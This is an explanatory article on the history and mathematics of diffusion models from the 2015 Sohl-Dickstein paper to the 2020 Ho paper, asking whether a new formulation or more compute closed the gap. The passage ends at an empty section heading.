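# Diffusion models from 2015 to 2020, and whether new ideas or more compute closed the gap

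## What diffusion models are, and the claim that ideas held them back

A diffusion model is a machine-learning system that generates images, sounds or other data by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method, taking its central idea from the physics of processes such as ink spreading through water. It drew little notice for five years. Then *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) showed that a revised version could match the best image generators of the time. Variations on that design were later used in the text-to-image systems DALL·E 2, Stable Diffusion and Imagen. One explanation for the five-year gap is that the field had enough computing power but lacked an idea.

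### Generative models

A generative model learns from examples which data are likely, then produces new examples that follow the same pattern. Quanta Magazine's *The Physics Principle That Inspired Modern AI Art* illustrates this with an image of two grey pixels. Two numbers describe such an image, so every image is a point on a plane, and the kinds of image that occur often form clusters. The probability distribution is a surface above the plane that is higher where the points are denser. Picking points at random, more often where the surface is high, produces new images. The task is the same for a photograph with a million pixels, except that it needs a million axes.

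The difficulty is that probabilities must add up to one. A neural network can easily assign a positive number to any image, but turning those numbers into probabilities means dividing by their total over every possible image, which no computer can calculate. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) treats the main families of generative model as different ways around this obstacle.

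Autoregressive models produce an image one value at a time, each conditional on the values before it. Multiplying the conditional probabilities gives the exact probability of the whole image, but generating the values in sequence is slow. Variational autoencoders (VAEs) pair an encoder, which compresses an image into a short random code, with a decoder, which turns codes back into images. Their images tend to be blurry because the decoder averages over different images whose codes overlap. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), which date from 2014, train a generator to produce images that a second network, trained to detect generated images, classifies as real. GANs produced the sharpest images for most of the following six years, but they are hard to train, and a GAN trained on many kinds of animal may end up generating only dogs.

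### Adding noise and taking it away

A diffusion model has two halves. The forward process takes a real image and adds a little Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve) at each of many steps, 1,000 of them in the 2020 version. Each step also shrinks the pixel values slightly to stop them from growing without limit. By the end, nothing recognisable remains. In the 2020 version, the forward process is fixed in advance rather than learned.

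All the learning happens in the reverse process. A neural network takes a noisy image and the step number, and estimates the slightly cleaner image from one step earlier. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly until it reaches step zero.

Splitting generation into small steps makes it much easier. A network that had to turn pure noise into a photograph in one step would face an enormous number of equally good answers, while a small step leaves little to guess. Small steps also simplify the mathematics. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues used a 1949 result that if a forward step adds only a little Gaussian noise, its reversal is very nearly Gaussian too, so the network only has to supply a mean and, if the designer wants it, a spread. Learning a complicated distribution becomes a long series of regression problems, in which a network learns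 to predict numbers from other numbers. In *Perspectives on diffusion*, the researcher Sander Dieleman finds it somewhat surprising that this works, because small errors could build up over a thousand steps.

The arrangement resembles a VAE with a very long chain of codes, with the forward process as the encoder. Lai and colleagues attribute much of the method's stability to this encoder being fixed, because training an encoder and a decoder together makes deep VAEs unstable.

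In symbols, one forward step is

xₜ = √(1 − βₜ) · xₜ₋₁ + √βₜ · ε

where xₜ is the image after t steps, βₜ is a small number that sets how much noise step t adds, and ε is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance one. The squares of the two weights add up to one, so pixel values that start with variance one keep it.

Many such steps collapse into a single formula, because independent Gaussian noises add up to another Gaussian. After two steps the original image carries the weight √((1 − β₁)(1 − β₂)), and the accumulated noise has variance (1 − β₂)β₁ + β₂, which equals 1 − (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂). The same pattern holds for any number of steps. If ᾱₜ stands for the product of all the factors (1 − β) up to step t, then

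xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

where x₀ is the original image. (Some later texts, including the monograph by Lai and colleagues, write ᾱ for the square root of this quantity.) The formula matters in practice because it lets a training program jump straight to any noise level. The program picks an image, picks a step at random, and produces the noisy version in one calculation, without running through all the steps in between.

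A single pixel shows how it works. Take a fairly bright pixel with the value 204 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Ho and colleagues rescale pixel values to run from −1 to 1, which turns 204 into 0.6, and they let β rise in a straight line from 0.0001 at the first step to 0.02 at the last. Suppose the random draw ε happens to be −0.5, and keep that draw the same at every noise level for the sake of comparison:

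| Step t | ᾱₜ | Weight on the original | Weight on the noise | Noisy value xₜ | On the 0–255 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.897 | 0.947 | 0.321 | 0.408 | 179 |
| 250 | 0.524 | 0.724 | 0.690 | 0.089 | 139 |
| 500 | 0.079 | 0.280 | 0.960 | −0.312 | 88 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.006 | 1.000 | −0.496 | 64 |

A black pixel with the same draw of noise would end at 63 instead of 64, so by the last step the original brightness makes almost no difference. In reverse, the value 139 alone isn't enough to work out that the pixel began at 204. The network can make a good guess only because it also receives the rest of the image and has learned from many examples how neighbouring pixels are related.

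### How researchers score generative models

Some measures ask how much probability a model gives to real images, and others ask how good its own images look.

Log-likelihood belongs to the probability measures. It is the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to real images it did not see in training, and higher is better. A diffusion model cannot calculate it directly, since a given image could be the end point of countless different noisy paths and the exact answer would require a sum over all of them. Researchers use a variational bound instead, a quantity they can compute and that never exceeds the true log-likelihood:

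log p(image) ≥ average of log [ p(path) / q(path) ]

Here q(path) is the probability that the forward process turns the image into a particular series of noisy versions, and p(path) is the probability that the reverse process produces that series and the image at its end. The average runs over paths drawn from the forward process. For a diffusion model, the bound splits into roughly one term per step. Each term measures how far the network's denoising step is from the correct one, which has an exact formula because the original image is available during training. Raising the bound therefore means improving the network's denoising at each step.

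Bits per dimension expresses the log-likelihood in more familiar units. It is the negative log-likelihood in base 2, divided by the number of colour values in the image. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) explains that this negative log-likelihood is the number of bits that an ideal lossless compression scheme built on the model would need. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour photographs, are 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 values of 8 bits each. A model that scores 3 bits per dimension could compress such an image from 3,072 bytes to 1,152. Lower scores are better, and results for diffusion models usually carry an "at most" sign because they come from a bound.

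Two common measures of appearance rely on Inception, a neural network for classifying photographs. The Inception score, which Tim Salimans and colleagues proposed in 2016, is high when the classifier is confident about what each generated image shows and when the images as a whole cover many classes. Formally it is the exponential of the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the class probabilities for a single image and those for all generated images together. It involves no comparison with real images. The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which Martin Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017, does make that comparison. It takes the internal activations of the Inception network for a set of real images and a set of generated ones, fits a Gaussian to each set, and computes

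FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the means of the two Gaussians, Σ₁ and Σ₂ are their covariance matrices, and Tr adds up a matrix's diagonal. Lower is better, and zero means that the two fitted Gaussians coincide.

Theis and colleagues showed that a model's log-likelihood can be almost unrelated to the quality of its images. If an excellent model is mixed with pure static, so that 99 of every 100 images are worthless, the mixture still gives each real image at least a hundredth of the probability it had before. The log-likelihood therefore falls by at most the logarithm of 100, or about 6.6 bits. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the loss is roughly 0.002 bits per dimension, too little to notice in most published comparisons. Conversely, a program that stores its training images and returns them with a trace of invisible noise produces perfect-looking pictures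 but gives very low probability to any real image it has not stored.

The same split between likelihood and image quality appears in models that nobody designed as counterexamples. Ho and colleagues got excellent images from a model whose likelihood was not competitive, and found that more than half of the bits it needed to encode an image described details too fine to see. Kingma and Gao observe more generally, in *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation*, that the training objectives behind the diffusion models with the best-looking images tend to differ greatly from maximum likelihood.

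Scores from the mid-2010s need particular care. GANs don't assign probabilities to images, so researchers often estimated them by placing a small Gaussian blob on each of several thousand generated images and checking how well the blobs covered the test data, a technique called Parzen windows. When Theis and colleagues applied it to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a crude model based on clustering scored 313, while the real data scored only 243. The technique is therefore not much use for comparing methods. Bits per dimension is probably the fairest measure across the five years, as it is the only one for which Ho and colleagues list a figure for both the 2015 model and their own, but it doesn't capture the improvement in appearance that made the 2020 model famous.

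### The claim and its rivals

In Quanta Magazine's account, the 2015 model "lay dormant" until two young researchers made technical breakthroughs. They were Yang Song, who arrived at a closely related method in 2019 without knowing of the earlier work, and Jonathan Ho, who combined the two lines in 2020. That account is about ideas and does not discuss how much computing power the breakthroughs needed. Spelled out in full, the claim that ideas held diffusion models back has three parts:

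1. The method existed in 2015.
2. The computing power to make it work existed in 2015 as well.
3. What was missing was a reformulation, meaning a different way of posing the training problem that somebody could have written down and tested at the time.

The statement that the method existed in 2015 is hard to dispute. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models*, a survey from November 2026, still defines diffusion models by a process that destroys the data and a second process that runs it backwards, as Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed. The statement about computing power can be checked by calculating how many operations the 2020 training runs took and whether a university laboratory could have afforded them five years earlier. The statement about reformulation is harder to settle, because the 2020 model differed from the 2015 one in several ways at once. Testing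 it requires experiments that change one ingredient at a time.

There are at least three other explanations for the gap, and they could all be partly true.

Better networks are one possible explanation for the improvement. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues describe the networks in their model as multi-layer perceptrons, a basic design built from layers of simple units. Ho and colleagues used a U-Net, which shrinks an image and expands it again, with links between layers of equal resolution. They added self-attention, which lets distant parts of an image influence each other. On this account, the 2015 method was sound but needed a better network.

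Another possibility is that experiments became cheaper. A training run that was affordable in 2015 might still have been too expensive to repeat dozens of times with different settings, and researchers usually have to try many formulations before they find a good one. The blogger dynomight makes a similar argument about GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. As computing got cheaper, researchers could try more demanding models, the promising results drew in more people, and those people had more ideas. If diffusion models followed the same course, the missing idea came partly from cheaper hardware.

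Finally, the method may have lacked attention. GANs were producing far better pictures in 2015, so researchers had little reason to work on a slower method with worse results. A few people can take years to find a step that a crowded field would find in months, whatever hardware is available.

The answer bears on whether AI research could speed up without more computing power. If AI systems take over the work of AI researchers, the supply of ideas could grow very quickly while the number of chips stays the same. The main objection, as Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets it out, is that machine learning researchers have to run experiments to learn what works, and experiments need chips. Henry Josephson, in a guest post for the research group Epoch AI, sees a key question in whether the most important advances take a lot of compute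 to demonstrate. If a change of formulation that took little compute to test turned diffusion models from a curiosity into a leading method, then at least one major advance was held back by the lack of an idea, and more or faster thinkers might have found it sooner on the same machines. If the advance depended on years of cheaper experiments, or on networks that other researchers had developed at great expense, then it is much weaker evidence that thinking can substitute for hardware.

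## The first diffusion model in 2015 and how well it did

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein was a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford working on generative models, with a side interest in nonequilibrium thermodynamics, according to Quanta Magazine. He and his co-authors Eric Weiss, Niru Maheswaranathan and Surya Ganguli wanted a model without the drawbacks of either simple or flexible distributions. Simple ones, such as a Gaussian, are easy to fit and evaluate but can't describe photographs. With flexible ones, it is hard to make the probabilities add up to one. Their 2015 paper sets out a complete method for training, sampling from and scoring such a model, and much of its mathematics is still in the 2020 version. The method may be somewhat older than the paper, because one figure in their slides for a talk on it still carries the header of a manuscript under review for AISTATS 2014, a different conference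 from the one that published it.

### Running diffusion backwards

The slides explain the idea with dye in water. The dye's density represents a probability density, and diffusion destroys its structure until the dye is spread evenly. The process has an obvious direction from a distance but not under a microscope, because each particle makes small, random Gaussian jumps whether time runs forwards or backwards. Small Gaussian jumps should therefore be enough to reverse the diffusion, as long as they have the right average drift at each point.

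The other half of the idea came from annealed importance sampling, a statistical technique that Radford Neal published in 2001. It builds a chain that leads gradually from a simple distribution to a complicated one, and uses the chain to estimate the ratio of their normalising constants (the totals that turn positive numbers into probabilities). Its counterpart in physics is the Jarzynski equality, which recovers differences in free energy from measurements on a system driven out of equilibrium. Usually the complicated distribution is already defined, and the chain only helps to evaluate it. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues instead defined their model as the distribution at the end of the chain. Each step is a distribution whose probabilities already add up to one, so there is no normalising constant to estimate.

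"Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics" (2015) uses the same forward step for images that was used in 2020. It also presents a version for binary data, which flips bits at random, and tests it on a short repeating sequence.

Bayes' rule gives the exact reversal of one forward step:

q(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ) ∝ q(xₜ | xₜ₋₁) · q(xₜ₋₁)

The first factor on the right is the forward step, which is a narrow Gaussian in xₜ₋₁ with a width of about √βₜ. The second factor is the density of all images at noise level t − 1, which is complicated and unknown. But the logarithm of a smooth density is nearly linear over a distance as short as √βₜ, and multiplying a Gaussian by the exponential of a linear function moves its centre without changing its width. The product therefore depends on the data only through the position of its centre, which the network has to learn.

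The argument fails when the steps are large. Suppose a pixel is always either black or white. If one step replaces it with almost pure noise, the correct reversal is a choice between two values, which no single Gaussian can represent. A thousand small steps can represent it, since each one moves the pixel slightly towards black or white.

### Turning the bound into regression

The probability that the model gives to a real image is a sum over countless noisy paths, almost all of which contribute nothing. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues restricted attention to plausible paths by generating them with the forward process and correcting for having chosen them that way:

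p(x₀) = average over forward paths of [ p(x_T) · ∏ p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ) / q(xₜ | xₜ₋₁) ]

The product runs over all T steps, and the identity is exact. If the learned chain reversed the forward process perfectly, every path would give the same value inside the brackets, so one path would be enough. Physicists call a process slow enough for this to happen quasi-static.

A real model is imperfect, so the values vary from path to path, and estimating the average accurately could take a great many paths. Averaging the logarithm of the bracket instead gives the variational bound described earlier, which the 2015 paper labels K. After some algebra it becomes

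K = − Σ average of KL( q(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, x₀) ‖ p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ) ) + terms that depend only on the noise schedule

where the sum runs from step 2 to step T. Step 1 drops out because Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues gave the last reverse step a fixed form, which avoids an awkward edge effect at the clean image.

The first distribution in each KL divergence, q(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, x₀), is the correct denoising step for a known original x₀. It is a Gaussian, and in the notation of Ho and colleagues its mean and variance are

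μ̃ₜ = [√ᾱₜ₋₁ · βₜ / (1 − ᾱₜ)] · x₀ + [√(1 − βₜ) · (1 − ᾱₜ₋₁) / (1 − ᾱₜ)] · xₜ

β̃ₜ = [(1 − ᾱₜ₋₁) / (1 − ᾱₜ)] · βₜ

The mean is a weighted sum of the original and the noisy image, with nearly all the weight on the noisy one. The pixel in the earlier example began at 0.6 and stood at 0.089 after 250 steps of the 2020 schedule. For step 249, the formula gives a mean of about 0.093 and a standard deviation of 0.07. The shift toward the original value is therefore less than a tenth of the size of the random jump, so it takes many such steps to recover the image.

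The second distribution in the KL divergence is the model's own step, a Gaussian whose mean μ and variance s² come from the network. For one pixel, the divergence between the two has a closed form:

KL = ½ · [ log(s² / β̃ₜ) + (β̃ₜ + (μ̃ₜ − μ)²) / s² − 1 ]

If the variance is fixed, only the squared difference between the two means is left to minimise. The network never receives x₀, so its best output is the average of μ̃ₜ over all the originals that could have produced the noisy image. Predicting an average from an input is ordinary regression, which researchers already knew how to do well with neural networks. The slides label the final formula "Unsupervised learning" and "Regression".

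### The noise schedule and the variances

More of the 2015 model was learned than of the 2020 one. Training adjusted the mean and variance of each reverse step, as well as the schedule β₂ to β_T, which sets how quickly the forward process destroys the image. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues fixed only β₁, at a small value, to prevent overfitting. To measure how changing the schedule would affect the bound, they held the random noise draws constant while varying β, a technique borrowed from VAEs.

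A footnote in the final revision of the 2015 paper reports that, in recent experiments, a fixed schedule, βₜ = 1/(T − t + 1), was just as effective as a learned one. In the image version, this schedule makes ᾱₜ fall linearly from one to zero, so it is 0.5 halfway through, compared with 0.079 in the 2020 schedule. Fixed schedules therefore predate the 2020 work, which used a different one.

The paper also contains the reasoning for fixing the variances instead of learning them. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues derived upper and lower limits on the entropy (the amount of randomness) of each reverse step. For images scaled to unit variance, these limits correspond to Gaussian steps with variance βₜ and β̃ₜ, respectively. Under the 2020 schedule, the two variances differ by a factor of about two at the second step but by only 0.6% at step 250, so learning the variance could bring almost no benefit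 for most of the chain. Ho and colleagues later cited these limits when they fixed the variance, and found that both values gave similar results.

### The network

For image datasets other than MNIST, the 2015 paper's appendix describes a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position, so the label "multi-layer perceptrons" makes the 2015 networks sound more primitive than they were. The MNIST network had only dense layers, in which every unit connects to the whole image. The CIFAR-10 network had a dense pathway alongside the convolutions.

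Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues used multi-scale convolution layers so that the network could relate distant parts of an image while still producing an output for every pixel. Each layer makes several smaller copies of its input by averaging neighbouring pixels, applies filters to every copy, enlarges the results to full size and adds them together. It then applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. Several of these layers feed into further layers that process each pixel separately.

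A U-Net also works at several resolutions, but it processes the shrunken image through its own layers before merging the resolutions. The 2015 layer merged its scales immediately, so its resizing and filtering steps together acted much like one convolution with a very wide filter. The network could use information from a wide area of the image, but it had little chance to build up a description of the overall layout before returning to individual pixels.

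The handling of time was more unusual. The same network served all 1,000 steps, yet its convolutional and dense layers did not receive the step number. For each pixel they produced a set of coefficients, and the last stage combined these with weights that depended on the step:

zᵢ(t) = Σⱼ yᵢⱼ · gⱼ(t)

Here yᵢⱼ is the j-th coefficient for pixel i, and the functions gⱼ are overlapping bumps spaced along the time axis, so only the coefficients whose bumps are near the current step matter much. The mean and the variance each had their own set of coefficients. A faint speckle might be texture at a low noise level and noise at a high one, and the hidden layers had to determine which it was from the image alone. Ho and colleagues instead gave the network the step number, encoded as a list of sine and cosine values called an embedding.

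Descriptions of the 2015 method often say that the network predicts the mean of the next, less noisy image. That is correct for the model as a whole, but the quantity that came out of the network was different. The network produced a value z for each pixel, and the model then moved the pixel a small fraction of the way towards it:

μ = x + Σ · (z − x)

where x is the noisy pixel and Σ is the variance of the step. In the example above, the mean should move from 0.089 to 0.093. To achieve that, z has to be about 0.86, since the variance is only about 0.005. This spared the network from having to output tiny corrections with great precision.

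Working backwards from the correct mean shows what the network was really learning. For small steps, the target for z is approximately

z ≈ 1.5 · xₜ − ε / √(1 − ᾱₜ)

where ε is the noise in the image. The noisy image is already available as an input, so the unknown part of the target is the noise, divided by a factor that depends on the step. The 2015 network was in effect already estimating the noise, but on a scale that changed enormously over the chain. At the first step of the 2020 schedule the divisor is 0.01, which makes the noise term 100 times larger than the noise itself, while at the last step the two are equal. A network that outputs ε directly, as in 2020, has a target of the same typical size at every step.

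### Training and released code

Most of the image models used T = 1,000 steps. A model of tree bark used 500, and a two-dimensional toy example of points arranged in a spiral used 40. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues wrote the training program in Theano, a library that calculated gradients automatically and could run on graphics cards. They trained most of the models with an optimiser that Sohl-Dickstein had helped develop, and used the more common RMSprop for CIFAR-10.

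Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues (2015) published a reference implementation that let anyone repeat the work, with a one-line command for training on MNIST and a longer one for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 command specifies six convolutional layers with 100 channels each, a dense pathway of six layers with 1,000 units, and batches of 200 images. The samples shown with it came from a long training run of 1,700 passes through the 50,000 training images, which amounts to 425,000 updates and 85 million noisy examples.

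In October 2015, the published code required development versions of two supporting libraries because the stable releases would not work. It was also a rewrite that used a different nonlinear function from the one in the paper. Sohl-Dickstein offered the original code on request but warned that it was "held together with duct tape".

### Results on digits, textures and photographs

The best result was on "dead leaves" images, which are artificial pictures of overlapping circles of many sizes. Researchers use them because they share many statistical properties with natural images but are simple to describe mathematically. On identical training and test data, the diffusion model reached a log-likelihood of 1.489 bits per pixel, compared with 1.244 for the previous best model, published by Lucas Theis and colleagues in 2012. (These figures are logarithms of a probability density, so higher is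 better.) The objects in the generated pictures were roughly circular, especially the small ones, and overlapped fairly consistently.

On MNIST the model scored 317 bits, slightly below the original GAN's 325 and above the next-best method's 309. Each score had a standard error of just under 3 bits, so the GAN's lead was about two standard errors of the difference. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues estimated the scores with the Parzen-window technique because most earlier results relied on it, but the technique is unreliable, so the near-tie with the GAN is weak evidence of which model was better. The slides list the two scores as 220 and 225 "bits", but those values are in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms, so the 220 is equal to 317 bits.

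CIFAR-10 was the hardest test, since its small photographs show animals and vehicles in many settings. Sohl-Dickstein told Quanta Magazine that you would squint at the first outputs and think, "that colored blob looks like a truck". He was excited because the samples had far more structure than any he had produced before. The samples have no standard score for visual quality, since the Inception score and FID did not exist yet.

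### Converting the CIFAR-10 likelihood

The one number that allows a comparison between 2015 and 2020 appears to be wrong in the 2020 paper. Ho and colleagues list the original diffusion model at no more than 5.40 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, against 3.75 for their own model with the best-looking samples. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues report 5.4, with an uncertainty of 0.2, but as a log-density in bits per pixel, for which higher rather than lower is better.

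The units in the 2015 table can be worked out from its figures. Next to each score, the table gives the improvement over a plain Gaussian with unit variance, so subtracting the improvement from the score gives the Gaussian's own score. For dead leaves this is 1.489 − 3.536 = −2.047 bits, which matches the theoretical value for one number with unit variance, −½ log₂(2πe). For CIFAR-10 it is 5.4 − 11.5 = −6.1 bits, about three times as much. A "pixel" in the CIFAR-10 row therefore means three colour values, and the scores refer to data rescaled to a variance of one.

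The conversion that follows is this reference's own calculation. Dividing 5.4 by three gives 1.8 bits of log-density per colour value. Returning from unit variance to the ordinary scale of 0 to 255 stretches the data by their standard deviation, which is about 64 for CIFAR-10. The same probability is then spread over 64 times the width, so the log-density falls by log₂ 64, or 6 bits. Reversing the sign to get a code length gives

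bits per dimension ≈ log₂ 64 − 5.4 / 3 = 6 − 1.8 = 4.2

The uncertainty in the original score contributes about 0.07, and an error of 5% in the standard deviation would contribute the same amount.

Colour values are whole numbers, and a continuous model can get an arbitrarily high log-density by placing extremely narrow spikes on them. Unless this is prevented, the log-density can't serve as a code length. An early version of the 2015 paper reported better CIFAR-10 results because the model had learned that the values came in 256 levels. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues corrected this by adding uniform noise to the data, as Theis and colleagues recommended. If the noise is exactly as wide as the gap between neighbouring levels, the average log-density can't exceed the log-probability that the model implicitly gives to the original whole numbers, so the comparison is fair.

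*Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016), by Aäron van den Oord and colleagues, independently confirms the result. Its comparison of published models on CIFAR-10 gives 4.20 bits per dimension for the 2015 diffusion model. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues thank van den Oord for discussions, and he co-wrote the note on evaluation with Theis, so he was well placed to get the units right. The table below combines those results with the 2020 ones.

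| Model | Bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Uniform distribution | 8.00 |
| Multivariate Gaussian | 4.70 |
| NICE (2014) | 4.48 |
| **Diffusion model, 2015** | **4.20** |
| Deep Gaussian mixtures (2014) | 4.00 |
| **Diffusion model, 2020, version with the best images** | **3.75** |
| **Diffusion model, 2020, trained on the variational bound** | **3.70** |
| RIDE (2015) | 3.47 |
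| PixelRNN (2016) | 3.00 |

The 2015 model's score of 4.20 put it in the middle of the field. A score of 5.40 would have made it worse than a single multivariate Gaussian, which captures only the average colours and the correlations between pixels.

With the correction, likelihood improved by about 0.45 bits per dimension between 2015 and 2020, rather than 1.65. Even the 2020 model remained well behind PixelRNN, an autoregressive model that was nearly five years old by then. The images improved from coloured blobs to convincing photographs with only a fairly modest gain in likelihood, which fits the finding of Theis and colleagues that likelihood and image quality can change almost independently. Researchers in 2015 who judged models by likelihood therefore had no obvious sign of how close the method was to producing good pictures.

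### Steering the samples

The 2015 paper also includes a method, which became important much later, for generating images that satisfy a condition, such as matching the undamaged part of a photograph. The method multiplies the model's distribution by a second function r(x), which is large for images that meet the condition and small for others. This is difficult with VAEs and many other models, because the product needs a new normalising constant.

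A diffusion model can apply the condition gradually, a little at each step. Suppose the network proposes a reverse step with mean μ and variance Σ. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues show in an appendix that the condition changes the mean to

μ + Σ · ∇ log r(x), with the gradient taken at x = μ

and leaves the variance alone. The derivation is the same piece of algebra that makes the reverse step Gaussian in the first place. The logarithm of the proposed step is a parabola centred on μ. If r changes smoothly, then log r is nearly a straight line across the narrow range where the step is likely to land. Adding a straight line to a parabola gives a parabola of the same width, with its peak moved by the variance times the slope.

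In the earlier example, the variance was about 0.005. If log r rises by 1 for each unit of brightness, the condition shifts the mean by 0.005, slightly more than the 0.004 that denoising moves it. A weak preference is therefore enough to change the outcome if it acts at every step. The result is an approximation, partly because the modified steps do not always form a proper probability distribution until they are renormalised.

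Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues demonstrated the approach on two tasks. For denoising, they added noise as strong as the image to CIFAR-10 photographs the model had not seen, and sampled clean images that could have produced the noisy ones. For inpainting, they replaced a square of 100 by 100 pixels in the middle of a photograph of bark with noise and had the model fill it in. The model continued a crack that entered the square from the left. For inpainting, r fixes the known pixels completely, so it has no usable gradient, but the multiplication can be done exactly.

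The formula does not limit r to damaged images. If r(x) is the probability that a classifier assigns to the label "dog", the same shift steers the model towards pictures of dogs. Classifier guidance, which helped diffusion models overtake GANs in 2021, uses the same principle.

### What was already there and what was missing

| | 2015 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps for most images | 1,000 | 1,000 |
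| Noise schedule | Learned, though a fixed one worked equally well | Fixed |
| Variance of the reverse steps | Learned | Fixed |
| Output of the network for the mean | A value towards which each pixel moves | The noise in the image |
| Training objective | Variational bound | Squared error with equal weight on every noise level |
| Network for colour photographs | Multi-scale convolutions and a dense pathway | U-Net with self-attention |
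| Where the step number enters | Only at the final stage | Through an embedding supplied to the network |

The forward process, the chain of Gaussian reverse steps and the bound all existed in 2015, as did public code and the dataset on which the 2020 model got its best-known results. Two of the differences in the table, the fixed schedule and the fixed variances, simplified the method, and the 2015 paper already contained reasons for both.

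The changes to the network's output and the training objective required no new equipment either. Each training example in 2015 already included a known draw of noise, so a researcher could have compared the network's output with that noise by changing a few lines of code. But the 2020 network also used self-attention and the sinusoidal embedding, which came from the Transformer, a 2017 design for processing language, so nobody could have built the full 2020 model in 2015.

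## Why few people worked on the method from 2015 to 2019

During the conference where the 2015 paper appeared, Ferenc Huszar (2015) wrote in *Unsupervised Learning by Inverting Diffusion Processes* that it was one of his favourites so far. He explained the method in a few paragraphs and noted that its training objective closely resembled that of a VAE. He also saw two drawbacks. He expected the depth of such models to be limited, because running the diffusion for longer would destroy more of the information about the original image. Every layer also had to be as large as the image itself, though he thought researchers could overcome this by combining the method with a VAE.

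The first worry applies to adding more noise, but not to dividing the same amount of noise into more steps. His remedy for the second worry resembles the design of Stable Diffusion, which in 2022 ran diffusion on images that an autoencoder had compressed.

This early interest led to little further work. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues posted eight versions of their paper between March and November 2015 and then stopped revising it. Yang Song did related work in 2019 as a doctoral student at Stanford, where Sohl-Dickstein had developed the method, yet he told Quanta Magazine that he "was not aware of diffusion models at all" at the time. The website Paper Digest now ranks the 2015 paper as the third most influential from its conference, but the paper probably owes that rank almost entirely to what happened from 2020 on.

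### Two attempts at a shorter chain

In 2017, two papers from the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms built on the 2015 method. Both replaced its 1,000 small steps with a few large ones.

Bordes, Honari and Vincent (2017), in *Learning to Generate Samples from Noise through Infusion Training*, used 15 steps for most datasets and 20 for CIFAR-10. They dropped the fixed forward process. Their training chain starts from noise and moves forward by the network's own steps, but at each step a few random pixels take their values from a real image:

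- with probability αₜ, the pixel takes (almost exactly) its value in the training image
- with probability 1 − αₜ, it takes the value that the network draws for it

On CIFAR-10, αₜ starts at zero and rises by 0.02 per step. The network learns to predict the finished training image from every stage of the chain. The pixels copied from that image give the network a faint resemblance to strengthen. When it generates new images, no pixels are copied, so it has to strengthen whatever resemblance appears by chance.

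In 2017, Bordes and colleagues also had to decide how much each noise level should count in training. The network makes larger errors at the noisy end of the chain, so they used a lower learning rate there to keep those errors from dominating. The weighting of noise levels later became one of the main changes in the 2020 objective.

Bordes and colleagues generated CIFAR-10 images with an Inception score of 4.62. A GAN that Salimans and colleagues had published in 2016 scored 4.36 without class labels and 8.09 with some labels, while real photographs scored 11.24. Bordes and colleagues based their network on that GAN's generator, which has one fully connected layer followed by three layers that enlarge the picture. This design suits a GAN, which draws an image from a short random code. A denoising network starts from an image that is already partly right, but this one lacked the direct links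 of a U-Net, so it had to redraw the whole picture at every step. The modest score may therefore be due as much to the network as to the training method.

*Variational Walkback* (2017), by Goyal, Ganguli and colleagues, kept the variational bound from the 2015 paper, which Surya Ganguli had co-written, but used the model itself as the forward process. The network defines a random step from one image to another. Training starts at a real image and applies that step repeatedly, doubling the variance of the noise each time, and the network learns to make the reverse of each step more probable. This helps correct a model that gives high probability to images unlike any in the data. Plain noise rarely produces such images, but the model's own steps tend to lead to them, so training can find them and make them less probable.

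Doubling the noise gets from an image to static quickly. The number of steps is

K = log₂(σ²ₘₐₓ / σ²) + n

where σ²ₘₐₓ is the variance of the data, σ² is the variance of the noise in an ordinary step, and n is a random number of extra steps without added heat. If the data vary 1,000 times as much as the noise in one step, about ten doublings are enough. Goyal and colleagues trained on chains of about 30 steps, and found that the model could then run for 100,000 steps on photographs of faces without drifting away from them.

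On CIFAR-10, Goyal and colleagues reported at most 4.40 bits per dimension with 30 steps and 5.20 with 20, compared with 5.40 for the 2015 model. The 5.40 appears to be an error, which Ho and colleagues also printed later. With the corrected value of 4.20, the 1,000-step 2015 model was better than its 30-step replacement, and it moves from last to third among the six entries in the 2017 comparison. Anyone who relied on the uncorrected figures in 2017 had good reason to think that the original method was a poor starting point.

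Besides better pictures, Goyal and colleagues wanted networks that, like the brain, did not need symmetric connections. They also discussed a possible link between their training rule and dreaming. They called work on directly training such step-by-step models "a relatively open niche".

Shortening the chain reduced accuracy for both groups, because both still used Gaussian steps, which are accurate only when small. In 2020, Ho and colleagues went back to 1,000 steps.

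Pascal Vincent, one of the three researchers behind infusion training, had shown in 2011 how denoising is related to the score, the gradient of the log-density of the data. This relation was central to the revival of diffusion models in 2019 and 2020. Vincent therefore knew the relevant mathematics well when he worked on a close relative of the 2015 method in 2017, but he took it in a different direction. This suggests that the missing step was not obvious to everyone working in the area.

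### What other researchers worked on

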